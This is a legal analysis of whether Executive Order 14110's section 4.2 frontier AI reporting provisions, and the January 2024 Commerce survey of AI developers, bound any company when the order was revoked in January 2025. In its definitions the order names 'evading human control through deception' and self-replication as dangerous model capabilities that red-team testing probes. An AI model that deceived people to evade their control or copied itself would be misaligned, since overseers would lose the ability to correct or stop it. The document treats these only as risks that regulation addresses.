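# Legal force of Executive Order 14110's frontier AI provisions when it was revoked in January 2025

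## The order's frontier AI measures and the ways they could bind a company

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's instruction to US federal agencies on how to promote and oversee artificial intelligence. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

The White House's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ran to 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it covered subjects such as fraud, civil rights, privacy, workers' interests and the government's own use of AI. A much smaller part dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the computing power used to train them. The measures in that part that could lead to a legal duty on a company make up section 4.2. Whether any of them did depends partly on that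 section's wording and partly on what an agency must do before a president's instruction can bind a private company.

### Two definitions

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that meets five conditions. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in support of powerful cyberattacks; and evading human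 control through deception. A model that met these conditions was covered even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

The fifth condition is awkward for a reporting scheme because a developer often cannot know what a model will be able to do until it exists. Section 4.2 therefore refers to "potential" dual-use foundation models and uses the amount of training computation, which a company can estimate beforehand, as a fallback.

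Red-team testing is a structured effort to find flaws and dangerous abilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Testers act as adversaries and look for harmful outputs, unforeseen behavior and ways to misuse the system.

### Section 4.2, clause by clause

Section 4.2(a)(i) concerned developers. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to do so. The companies were to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about:

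- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process;
- who owned and who held the model weights (the parameters of the finished model, which anyone who copies them can run), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, together with whatever the company had done in response to meet safety objectives.

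The tests in the last item were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Because the clause covers only testing a company "has conducted", it does not require a company to run any tests. Section 4.2(a) as a whole covers only reporting. It does not require a license or approval before release, and it does not cap what anyone may train.

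Section 4.2(a)(ii) concerned hardware and applied to a wider set of people. It directed the Secretary to require any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A data center owner could fall under this clause without ever having trained a model.

Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters were subject to the order's reporting requirements, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the definitions up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the requirements applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA. They also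 applied to any cluster whose machines were in a single data center, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 operations set for ordinary models. Real training runs are slower and would take longer. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could pass it in about 17 minutes at maximum speed. All the model thresholds measure the computation used in training, so a model above its threshold fell within the default conditions whether or not anyone had shown that it could do harm.

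Sections 4.2(c) to (e) covered cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet (the order calls this "Infrastructure as a Service"). They addressed the risk that a foreign customer might rent American machines to train a model useful for cyberattacks. Section 4.2(c) gave the Secretary 90 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to report to Commerce whenever a foreign person used their services for such a training run. The default test was harder to meet than the one in 4.2(b), because a model had to both require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster of the size just described. There was no lower threshold for biological data.

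Many foreign customers buy through resellers abroad, over whom Commerce has less control. The proposed regulations would therefore require US providers to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' training runs. Section 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days to propose a second set of regulations, which would require US providers to ensure that foreign resellers checked the identity of their foreign customers and kept records of their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses from which they logged in. The Secretary could exempt a provider for particular resellers, accounts or customers. Section 4.2(e) authorized the Secretary to carry out these measures using the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a statute on foreign economic dealings in a declared national emergency.

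The grammatical subject throughout is the Secretary of Commerce, who must act, and the companies appear only as the parties the Secretary would act on.

| Clause | Instruction to the Secretary | Deadline | Who would carry any eventual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)(i) | "shall require" reports on models | 28 January 2024 | Developers of potential dual-use foundation models |
| 4.2(a)(ii) | "shall require" reports on clusters | 28 January 2024 | Anyone with a large computing cluster |
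| 4.2(b) | "shall define" technical conditions, using the defaults until then | None | Nobody separately; it fixes the reach of 4.2(a) |
| 4.2(c) | "propose regulations" on foreign training runs | 28 January 2024 | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers |
| 4.2(d) | "shall propose regulations" on identity checks | 27 April 2024 | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers |
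| 4.2(e) | "authorized to take such actions" as may be necessary | None | Nobody until the Secretary acts |

The order told the Secretary to require reports, which meant making reporting mandatory by whatever lawful means the Secretary had. Its instruction to propose regulations was weaker, because the Secretary could fulfill it by putting a draft out for comment. Section 4.2(e) also allowed the Secretary to issue binding rules on cloud providers, but it set no deadline for them.

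Officials have sometimes blurred the difference between instructing the Secretary of Commerce and binding a company. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that took on this work, first described section 4.2(a) correctly, as a provision that "directs the Secretary of Commerce to require" reports. Two pages later, BIS wrote that section 4.2(a)(ii) "mandates" that owners of large computing clusters "must report" them, as if Biden had ordered the owners directly, which the order's wording does not support.

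### From an instruction to a duty

The same is true of executive orders on other subjects. A House committee observed in 1957 that such orders generally govern the actions of officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*). An order has the force of law only if it draws on a power that the president already holds. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal introduction for Congress, says that this power must come from either the Constitution or a grant by Congress, and that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

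The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which also involved an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman told the Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. The closing provisions of Biden's order reflected this limit by requiring agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". So when Biden told the Secretary to require something of a company, the Secretary still needed a law that authorized the requirement.

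The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for the national defense, to require the reports in section 4.2(a). Section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel", lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence clarifying that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Whether section 705 covers reports on AI models is contested.

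Section 705 gives its power to the president, and an agency can use it only if the president delegates it. President Barack Obama did so in Executive Order 13603, the White House's *National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012). The order told the Secretary of Commerce to analyze the capabilities of the industrial base. It also delegated to agency heads, with some exceptions, the president's powers under the title of the Act that contains section 705, and let them delegate those powers further. Commerce delegated its share to BIS. This delegation was made in a separate order, eleven years before Biden's. The 2012 order is still in use, and Trump amended another part of it in 2026 in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*.

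Even when a statute and a delegation authorize an agency to act, a company has no obligation until the agency uses that authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a suitable way to do so, the compulsory survey. It proposed its survey regulations in March 2015 and made them final that July. Under these regulations, which BIS reprints in *Industrial Base Surveys*, anyone who receives a survey must return a complete and adequate response by the date in the covering letter, unless BIS grants an exemption or more time. A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a failure to respond. If the recipient does not comply, BIS may issue a subpoena, and the government may ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

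Because the general regulations were already in force, BIS could send questions to companies without issuing a new regulation each time, as it did when it surveyed selected AI developers on 26 January 2024. But a survey binds only those who receive it, and it covers one set of answers due by a particular date. Biden had told Commerce to obtain information continually from every company that met the technical conditions. BIS could have kept sending surveys, but it would have had to find each new developer first. A regulation is better suited to continual collection because it applies to everyone who fits its terms, including companies the agency doesn't know about.

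The measures for cloud providers rested on a different statute, IEEPA, and section 4.2(e) of Biden's order delegated the powers needed for those on training runs and resellers. Trump had already ordered the Secretary, on 19 January 2021, to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites that earlier order as its starting point. Both presidents had asked for regulations, so it would take a final rule to create a duty for the providers.

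### Proposed rules and final rules

A federal agency usually makes a regulation in two stages. It first publishes a proposed rule, which sets out its plan, its legal authority and, in most cases, the full proposed text. Anyone may comment, typically for 30 to 60 days. The agency must then decide, based on the whole record, whether to issue the rule, change it, publish a further proposal if the changes are large, or abandon the effort (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013). If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of federal rules in force. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 if it is a significant rule. The agency must also send it to Congress, which can pass a resolution to void it.

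A rule's text becomes law for people outside the agency only at the end of the rulemaking process. The Department of Transportation's *Rulemaking Process* describes rules that implement a statute as legally binding on the agency and the public. A proposed rule has no such force, however detailed its text and however firmly the agency intends to adopt it.

A federal appeals court held in a tax dispute that a proposed regulation does not change existing rules. In *LeCroy Research Systems Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the tax authorities wanted to hold an exporter to a sixty-day payment deadline for the years between 1972, when they proposed it, and 1976, when they made it final. They had promised that any change to their published guidance that hurt taxpayers would apply only to the future, and they argued that the 1972 proposal was such a change. Judge Winter (1984) rejected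 the argument, writing that "Proposed regulations are suggestions made for comment; they modify nothing." Winter conceded that a taxpayer is usually safer complying with a proposal, because the authorities could often apply a final tax regulation to past years. A company may well spend money preparing for a rule it expects without having any duty to comply.

An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can skip the proposal stage and publish an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and which the agency may revise later in light of comments. BIS instead labeled both of its 2024 drafts "Proposed rule" and asked for comments. The January draft covered cloud providers, and the September draft covered quarterly reports from developers.

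## Three accounts of what the revocation removed

Reporters, lawyers and advocates disagreed about what Trump had removed on 20 January 2025. Much of the press said leading AI developers had been required to give the government their safety test results until that day. Several law firms and policy analysts thought little was in force to remove. Critics of Biden's order said the government had never had the power to demand such reports. Some organizations gave more than one of these accounts, occasionally in the same document.

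### A working duty ended

Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation "immediately halts the implementation of key safety and transparency requirements". It said Biden's mandate "had required" leading companies to give the government their test results and other critical information. Shepardson's Reuters article *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described a duty to share the results before releasing a system to the public. Section 4.2 set no deadline tied to release, although continual reports on training would often have arrived before a release. Axios (2025) noted that agencies had already implemented much of the order, but said the requirement to share test results "is now gone".

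The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) made the most specific claim, describing the requirement as "still in effect until Monday", the day of the revocation. According to the article, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had earlier made public commitments to Biden's administration that welcomed outside oversight. Biden then went further, using the Defense Production Act to compel companies to share information about models above a certain threshold. But the article also said the public knew little about how "those confidential exchanges" had worked.

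Safety advocates treated the loss as serious. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), Nicole Gill, the advocacy group's executive director, said that developers would "no longer be required to test or report" the cyber and physical threats their models pose. In Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked whether it had been "too much to ask AI developers for transparency" about safety testing and warned that the repeal would leave the public unprotected.

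Some lawyers agreed that a duty had existed. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote that large laboratories such as Google and OpenAI "faced reporting requirements under the EO". The law firm Davis Polk told clients in *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* (2025) that the repeal "nullifies" the order's requirement for developers to report safety test results. The note also quotes a White House fact sheet that justified the revocation as a way to remove "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. Trump's White House therefore also implied that the order had burdened companies.

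Opponents of the order often described the same duty and welcomed its removal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), the required sharing of test results was "now off the table". Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the newspaper that Biden's approach had in practice given agencies closed-door access to the most powerful models, and that they could use this access to press developers for changes before release. Cochrane was describing something broader than the reporting duty in Section 4.2(a), which called only for reports and gave officials no right to use or inspect a model.

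Most of these writers traced the duty to Biden's order or to the Defense Production Act, but neither could require a company to report until Commerce acted. The 2024 survey would give their case a much stronger basis. Recipients had to answer it, and officials later said that companies had complied. If so, Commerce was already collecting reports without a new rule. By revoking the order, Trump withdrew the instruction to keep collecting them.

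### Little was in force

*Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, David Robusto's explainer for the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the repeal a major shift in policy but says "its immediate impact is limited". BIS had proposed the reporting rule, but the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, so Robusto calls its requirements "theoretical". Commerce had not finished the cloud rule either.

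Robusto wrote that both proposals were on hold because of Trump's regulatory freeze, a separate memorandum issued on the day of the revocation. The memorandum told agencies to stop issuing new rules until the new administration had reviewed them. New presidents commonly order such freezes, and this one would have stopped both proposals even if Trump had not revoked Biden's order.

Law firms made the same point about the missing final rules. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* said that BIS "had not issued a final rule" on reporting before the revocation, and that the new administration might block one. Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025) called the reporting rule "pending" and suggested that Trump's advisers might choose not to finalize it. Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* (2025) listed the cloud rule among the proposals the freeze might affect.

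Other commentators thought there was little to remove because agencies had finished much of their work. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". Givens was referring to agencies' reports and recommendations, which anyone could still use. Mintz counted more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils, and so called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move". The Conference Board, a business research group, also judged that agencies had completed much of their work and added that the AI Safety Institute had a separate legal foundation. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) noted that the Biden administration had reported meeting its goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines in 2025.

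For frontier AI, the unfinished rules matter more than the finished reports. The White House could accurately count the rule for cloud providers as a completed task once Commerce had published a draft, even though the draft did not yet require providers to do anything.

Those who thought little was in force could also have answered the argument based on the survey, although Robusto and Baker McKenzie do not mention it. BIS had sent the survey almost a year before the revocation, and a company that had answered in full would have had no further obligation unless BIS asked again.

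### The duty was never lawful

Another group held that the government had no authority to demand the reports, so Trump had withdrawn an overreach rather than a valid duty. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief written shortly before the revocation, Mehra (2025) argued that section 4.2 went beyond the Defense Production Act. In the week of the revocation, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, repeated an earlier judgment that Biden's order stretched executive power "well beyond statutory limits", and credited Trump with returning AI policy to a "more sensible and constitutional footing". Twenty states had already made the objection in a letter to Commerce led by Sean Reyes, then the Utah Attorney General. Representative Nancy Mace raised concerns about the use of the Act at a March 2024 hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", described in the House Oversight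 Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). That October, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the reporting rule as an abuse of the Act.

### How the accounts talk past each other

Much of the confusion comes from the word "requirement", which commentators used for Biden's instruction to Commerce, for whatever Commerce had already demanded of developers, and for the reporting rule that BIS had proposed but not adopted.

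Americans for Responsible Innovation used the word "requirement" in two of these ways within days. In the group's first statement on the repeal, *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie wrote that it "ends a requirement" for frontier developers to share safety test results. Robusto's later explainer for the group discussed the reporting duty only as a proposed rule whose requirements had never taken effect. Both statements could be true, because BIS could have imposed a duty through the survey without finishing the rule.

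Baker McKenzie likewise described Biden's instruction and then the proposed rule, with nothing in between. The reporting rule was never made final, so it bound nobody, but a company could still have owed a report because BIS had another way to demand one. The survey is equally weak evidence that a requirement was "still in effect until Monday". BIS demanded answers from some developers in early 2024, but the survey does not establish whether any of them still owed something in January 2025.

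Several accounts treat proposed rules and existing requirements as if revocation affected them in the same way. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that both proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit test results had halted on 20 January. Halting a requirement frees a company from an existing duty, whereas halting a proposal only stops a duty from arising later. Gibson Dunn correctly called the cloud rule a notice of proposed rulemaking, but then wrote that it "imposes restrictions" on cloud providers, which a proposal cannot do. The trade association NetChoice praised Trump for ending Biden's AI "red tape wishlist", which suggests measures not yet in force, and in the next paragraph for repealing "restrictive rules", which suggests binding ones.

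Some commentators were also confused about whom Biden had addressed. In The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that the order "directed private companies" to share their red-team results, although Biden's instruction went to the Secretary of Commerce. Gill, Mehra and the Utah attorney general, a group that included both supporters and critics of the order, all described mandatory tests, which section 4.2(a) did not call for. Supporters who regretted the repeal and critics who welcomed it both had reason to make the order sound stronger than it was.

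Some of the disagreement was only about scope. Baker McKenzie counted 150 requirements on more than 50 federal agencies and other government bodies, and most of the requirements did not concern frontier developers. When Givens said the order's work was complete, or Robusto said the impact of repeal was limited, they were judging this whole program. Axios could therefore say without contradiction both that agencies had carried out much of the order and that one important requirement was gone.

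The argument about legality is separate from the argument about what companies did. A company might answer a survey it considered unlawful to avoid fighting a subpoena in court, so Mehra's reading of the statute could be correct even if developers had sent reports. Among the critics, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to the proposed rule, while Mehra and the twenty states objected to the order behind it.

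### The questions that divide them

Four questions remain once these confusions are out of the way.

1. **Did any company owe the government a report on 20 January 2025?** Gill and much of the press assumed that developers did. The answer depends on what BIS asked in the 2024 survey, whom it asked, and whether any answers were still due a year later.

2. **Did the Defense Production Act allow the government to demand the reports?** If it did not, the revocation ended a practice that companies could have challenged in court. If it did, Trump gave up the use of a valid power, which a later president could take up again for as long as the statute remained in force.

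3. **Did either proposed rule have any legal effect?** A proposal ordinarily imposes no duty. But Gibson Dunn observed that the cloud rule "relied significantly" on Biden's order, so the revocation might have weakened the basis for finishing it. The proposal also drew on Trump's own order of January 2021.

4. **What does revoking an order do to acts that agencies have already taken under it?** Davis Polk wrote as if the reporting requirement fell with the order. Hunton Andrews Kurth, in The National Law Review, found it unclear how far actions already under way had stopped or should stop, and raised the same doubt about final rules based partly on the order. On 23 January, Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and told agencies to "suspend, revise,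 or rescind" whatever conflicted with the new policy. That instruction assumes that at least some of those acts had outlasted the revocation.

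## The January 2024 survey of AI developers

Probably no AI developer had to report to the government on 20 January 2025, although the documents that would settle this do not appear to be public. The reporting rule was still a proposal, so the only known source of a duty to report was the survey that BIS had sent to selected companies on 26 January 2024. Those companies had to answer it, but it is less clear whether they had to keep reporting after answering once.

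### How a survey binds its recipients

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, gives a BIS survey its legal force. Besides authorizing questionnaires, it lets the president require reports and recordkeeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power to require reports can cover either a single report or a regular series, so the text of the statute does not establish which one BIS demanded in 2024.

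Congress set two conditions that must be met before the power is used. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held its power to compel answers through Executive Order 13603, Obama's 2012 order on defense resources. In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS cited that delegation as its authority to carry out section 4.2(a) of Biden's order. Biden's order gave BIS a reason to question AI developers, but BIS could already compel answers. A BIS web page for a different set of surveys cites section 705 and the 2012 order and does not mention Biden's.

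A company that wanted to resist the survey might have argued that BIS had not been delegated the power to enforce it by subpoena. Section 802 of the 2012 order, which delegates the power to agencies, mentions subpoenas only in connection with certain parts of that order. Section 104, which BIS cites as the basis for its industry studies, is not one of them. BIS could reply that the list of delegated powers begins with "shall include" and so need not be complete. BIS wrote its regulations on the assumption that it can issue subpoenas to enforce a survey.

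Those regulations make up part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS and its predecessors had run compulsory surveys since the mid-1980s, and BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) that it was putting its existing practice into one published text. BIS and the agency that requested the study choose recipients by how likely they are to have relevant information. A remote connection is enough, such as that of a raw materials supplier several transactions away from the finished product. A company could therefore have to answer an AI survey without having trained anything near the 10^26 threshold.

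A company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. BIS may exempt a company if answering would be impractical, or if the company has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, or has been in business for less than a year. The last of these could have helped a very new AI laboratory. Asking for an exemption or more time does not suspend the deadline. A company may ask for several extensions in a row, but each generally lasts no more than two weeks, and BIS will not grant one that would delay its study.

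If a company refuses to comply and a court orders it to, the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. The maximum criminal fine of $10,000 would hardly deter a company that can pay for a frontier training run, so the threat of contempt or a year in prison would have mattered more.

BIS treats every answer as confidential and may disclose one only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. This rule is why nobody outside government has seen the developers' reports. But it applies to what companies submit, so its terms would not have stopped BIS from publishing the blank questionnaire, the deadline or the number of recipients.

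### The paperwork clearance

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 also requires the federal requests for information it covers to display a currently valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' forms. Without that number, recipients do not have to answer and cannot be penalized for ignoring the request. A developer that received a form without the number could have relied on this protection even if section 705 authorized every question.

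BIS already had a standing clearance for surveys of many industries, OMB control number 0694-0119, titled "National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the US Industrial Base." BIS lists section 705 and two older executive orders as the authority for it, so this part of the legal basis did not depend on Biden's order either. Most surveys under the clearance ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and some add a few non-standard questions to suit the industry. Questions about red-team tests and the protection of model weights would have departed greatly from the usual template, but OMB reviews each survey before BIS distributes it.

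In its September 2024 notice, BIS said it intended to use control number 0694-0119 for the quarterly reports, but it did not say which number the January survey had carried. The survey probably carried the standing clearance's number, because that clearance exists for section 705 surveys and BIS says survey cover pages usually show the control number. Confirming this would require a copy of the form. One would normally be on the government website to which BIS directs readers for past surveys under the clearance and their background papers.

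### Who received the survey and what BIS asked

BIS has disclosed very little about the survey. In the September notice, it wrote that it had issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. That was two days before the deadline Biden had set for Commerce to start requiring reports. BIS did not name the companies or say how many there were.

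According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, BIS had surveyed "select companies" and collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. BIS mentioned only developers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since some large technology companies train models and also rent out computing power. The difference matters for section 4.2(a)(ii), the instruction on large computing clusters, because it also covered data center owners that trained no models, and such owners do not fit BIS's description of the companies it surveyed.

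Few companies, and possibly none, met the order's default conditions. BIS estimated in September 2024 that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and said that all of them were well-resourced technology companies. It also said that the minimum computing threshold for reporting "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a public tracker of large AI models.

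Some readers dropped the lower end of the range, which was zero. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) gave the figure as no more than 15, and the trade group CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) treated it as 15. The zero matters because it means that, nearly eight months after surveying the industry, BIS would not say publicly that even one company met the conditions. BIS may have preferred to rely on public data to avoid hinting at confidential answers.

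The estimate does not reliably show how many companies received the survey, because BIS had also written to companies that were only planning a model, and part 702 does not tie its surveys to any computing threshold.

On the questions themselves, BIS said only that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". That suggests questions about training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. The best evidence of anything more specific comes from a trade association's comments on the reporting rule, SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). SIIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, has nearly 400 member companies. It referred to BIS's "initial survey" and asked for changes that make most sense if some of its members had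 seen the form:

- BIS should let companies explain how their safety frameworks are evolving, and should focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment.
- Its questions should reflect the real role of external evaluators, who can inform a company's assessment of risk but usually cannot judge whether a model is suitable for release.
- The set of benchmarks it collected to measure general performance would need updating, because benchmarks are imperfect and developers can game them.
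- Questions about tests for dangerous capabilities should become more precise as the science improves.

SIIA also called for a consistent way to count training computation, noting that leading developers had agreed on principles for this since the initial survey. It objected to sending encrypted files by email with the password in a separate email. The reporting rule called for notifications by email but did not mention passwords, so SIIA may have been describing how companies had returned their answers to the January survey.

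If so, BIS had asked about matters that section 4.2(a) does not mention, such as pauses and the role of outside evaluators. The evidence is indirect, because SIIA quoted no questions and some of its advice may have concerned the future questionnaire for quarterly reports. CCIA asked BIS to develop that questionnaire "through an open consultation".

The deadline for answers is not public either. In September, BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey", so at least some had completed it by then. It did not say how many, or whether any recipient had failed to answer, asked for an exemption or returned an incomplete form.

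### How officials described the duty

Officials described a broader reporting duty when the survey went out than they did later in the year. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the duty at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), dated the day BIS sent the survey, summarized her as saying that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to impose it. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, which credits the magazine Wired, Raimondo said the survey would require companies to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data.

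Taken literally, Raimondo's remark would mean a permanent duty that arose again with each model. But it is too broad to be an exact account of what Biden had asked for, because the order's default conditions covered only very large training runs, and most new language models fell far below them. Raimondo appears to have been simplifying the policy for her audience.

Three days after BIS sent the survey, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day actions. Its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), said that agencies had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. It said these companies "now must share this information" and must also report large computing clusters. Its description of this duty did not mention a survey. Mayer Brown wrote only in September, after reading the proposed reporting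 rule, that the January statement now appeared to refer to a survey.

Another official made the duty sound like a safety check. Carrier Management (2024) reported on 30 January that the administration would "start implementing" a requirement to disclose safety test results. It quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar". Section 4.2(a) did not require systems to be safe before release, and a company that reported alarming test results would have complied with it. Press reports on the revocation a year later again described a duty tied to release.

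In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release on the proposed reporting rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS confirmed in its notice that week that the survey was still mandatory. But "pilot" suggests a trial run for a larger system, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier announcement that the reporting requirement was already in place.

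The clearest official statement about compliance came at the order's first anniversary. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on 30 October, developers "have notified" Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains a nearly identical sentence, so the two amount to one piece of evidence. It is good evidence that companies had reported on all three subjects, but it does not show how many did so or whether any reported more than once. Both documents add that Commerce had proposed a rule to require the information every quarter, which suggests that it did not yet require regular reports.

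### One answer or continuing reports

The regulations suggest that a recipient owed only one set of answers. Part 702 requires a response by the date in the covering letter but imposes no general duty to update that response when circumstances change. BIS wrote in 2015 that "Surveys are one-time exercises", but it was estimating the effect on small businesses, so the phrase describes its practice and does not limit its power.

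Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, called the January exercise an "initial one-off survey". Bullock (2024) explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the government had long used section 705 mainly for studies that covered one industry over a limited period and ended in a long written assessment. BIS had conducted such a study of the AI industry in 1994. Bullock saw the reporting rule as a departure because BIS would collect information indefinitely.

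BIS's September 2024 account is stronger evidence. It wrote in the past tense that it had "collected" information through the survey. Under the proposed rule, a company that had already answered in full would not have to repeat its answers, but would have to report "any additions, updates, or changes to the information since the survey". BIS presented these updates as a requirement of the new rule. It did not mention an existing duty to provide them or explain how such a duty fitted with the quarterly schedule, though it would have had good reason to do both if recipients had already owed updates.

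One argument for a continuing duty is that Biden told Commerce to require information "on an ongoing basis". If the survey called for only one answer, Commerce had not fully carried out that instruction when the White House announced that the 90-day actions were complete. Raimondo's remark about every new model also fits a continuing duty. So does the White House's statement that companies "now must share" their information, although on 29 January that would also have been true of a duty to answer once, because the survey was three days old and answers were presumably still due.

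A continuing duty was also legally possible. Bullock found nothing in the Defense Production Act to prevent a survey from running continuously, and part 702 covers any "other request for information" as well as a standard questionnaire. BIS could have instructed recipients to report each new training run as it was planned, and the regulations would have required them to comply.

Whether BIS did so depends on the form and its covering letter. A secretary's remarks at a public event could not add to what those documents required of a company. The September notice is a better guide to their contents because BIS wrote it after collecting answers and had to explain to the same companies what would change. The single-answer reading is therefore more likely, but the unpublished questionnaire could still prove it wrong.

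### What could still have been due in January 2025

Even if the survey required only one response, a company could still have had a response outstanding on the day of the revocation because it had missed the deadline or because BIS had asked again.

| Company's position | Report owed on 20 January 2025? | Public evidence that any company was in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in full and received no later request | No | BIS wrote of companies that had completed the survey |
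| Never answered and had no exemption | Yes, long overdue | None found |
| Sent an incomplete answer that BIS returned | Yes, until the company corrected it | None found |
| Had instructions to report each new model | Yes, if it had a new model to report | Raimondo's remark, against BIS's later notice |
| Received a second survey | Yes, until it answered | None found |
| Never received a survey | No | The reporting rule was only a proposal |

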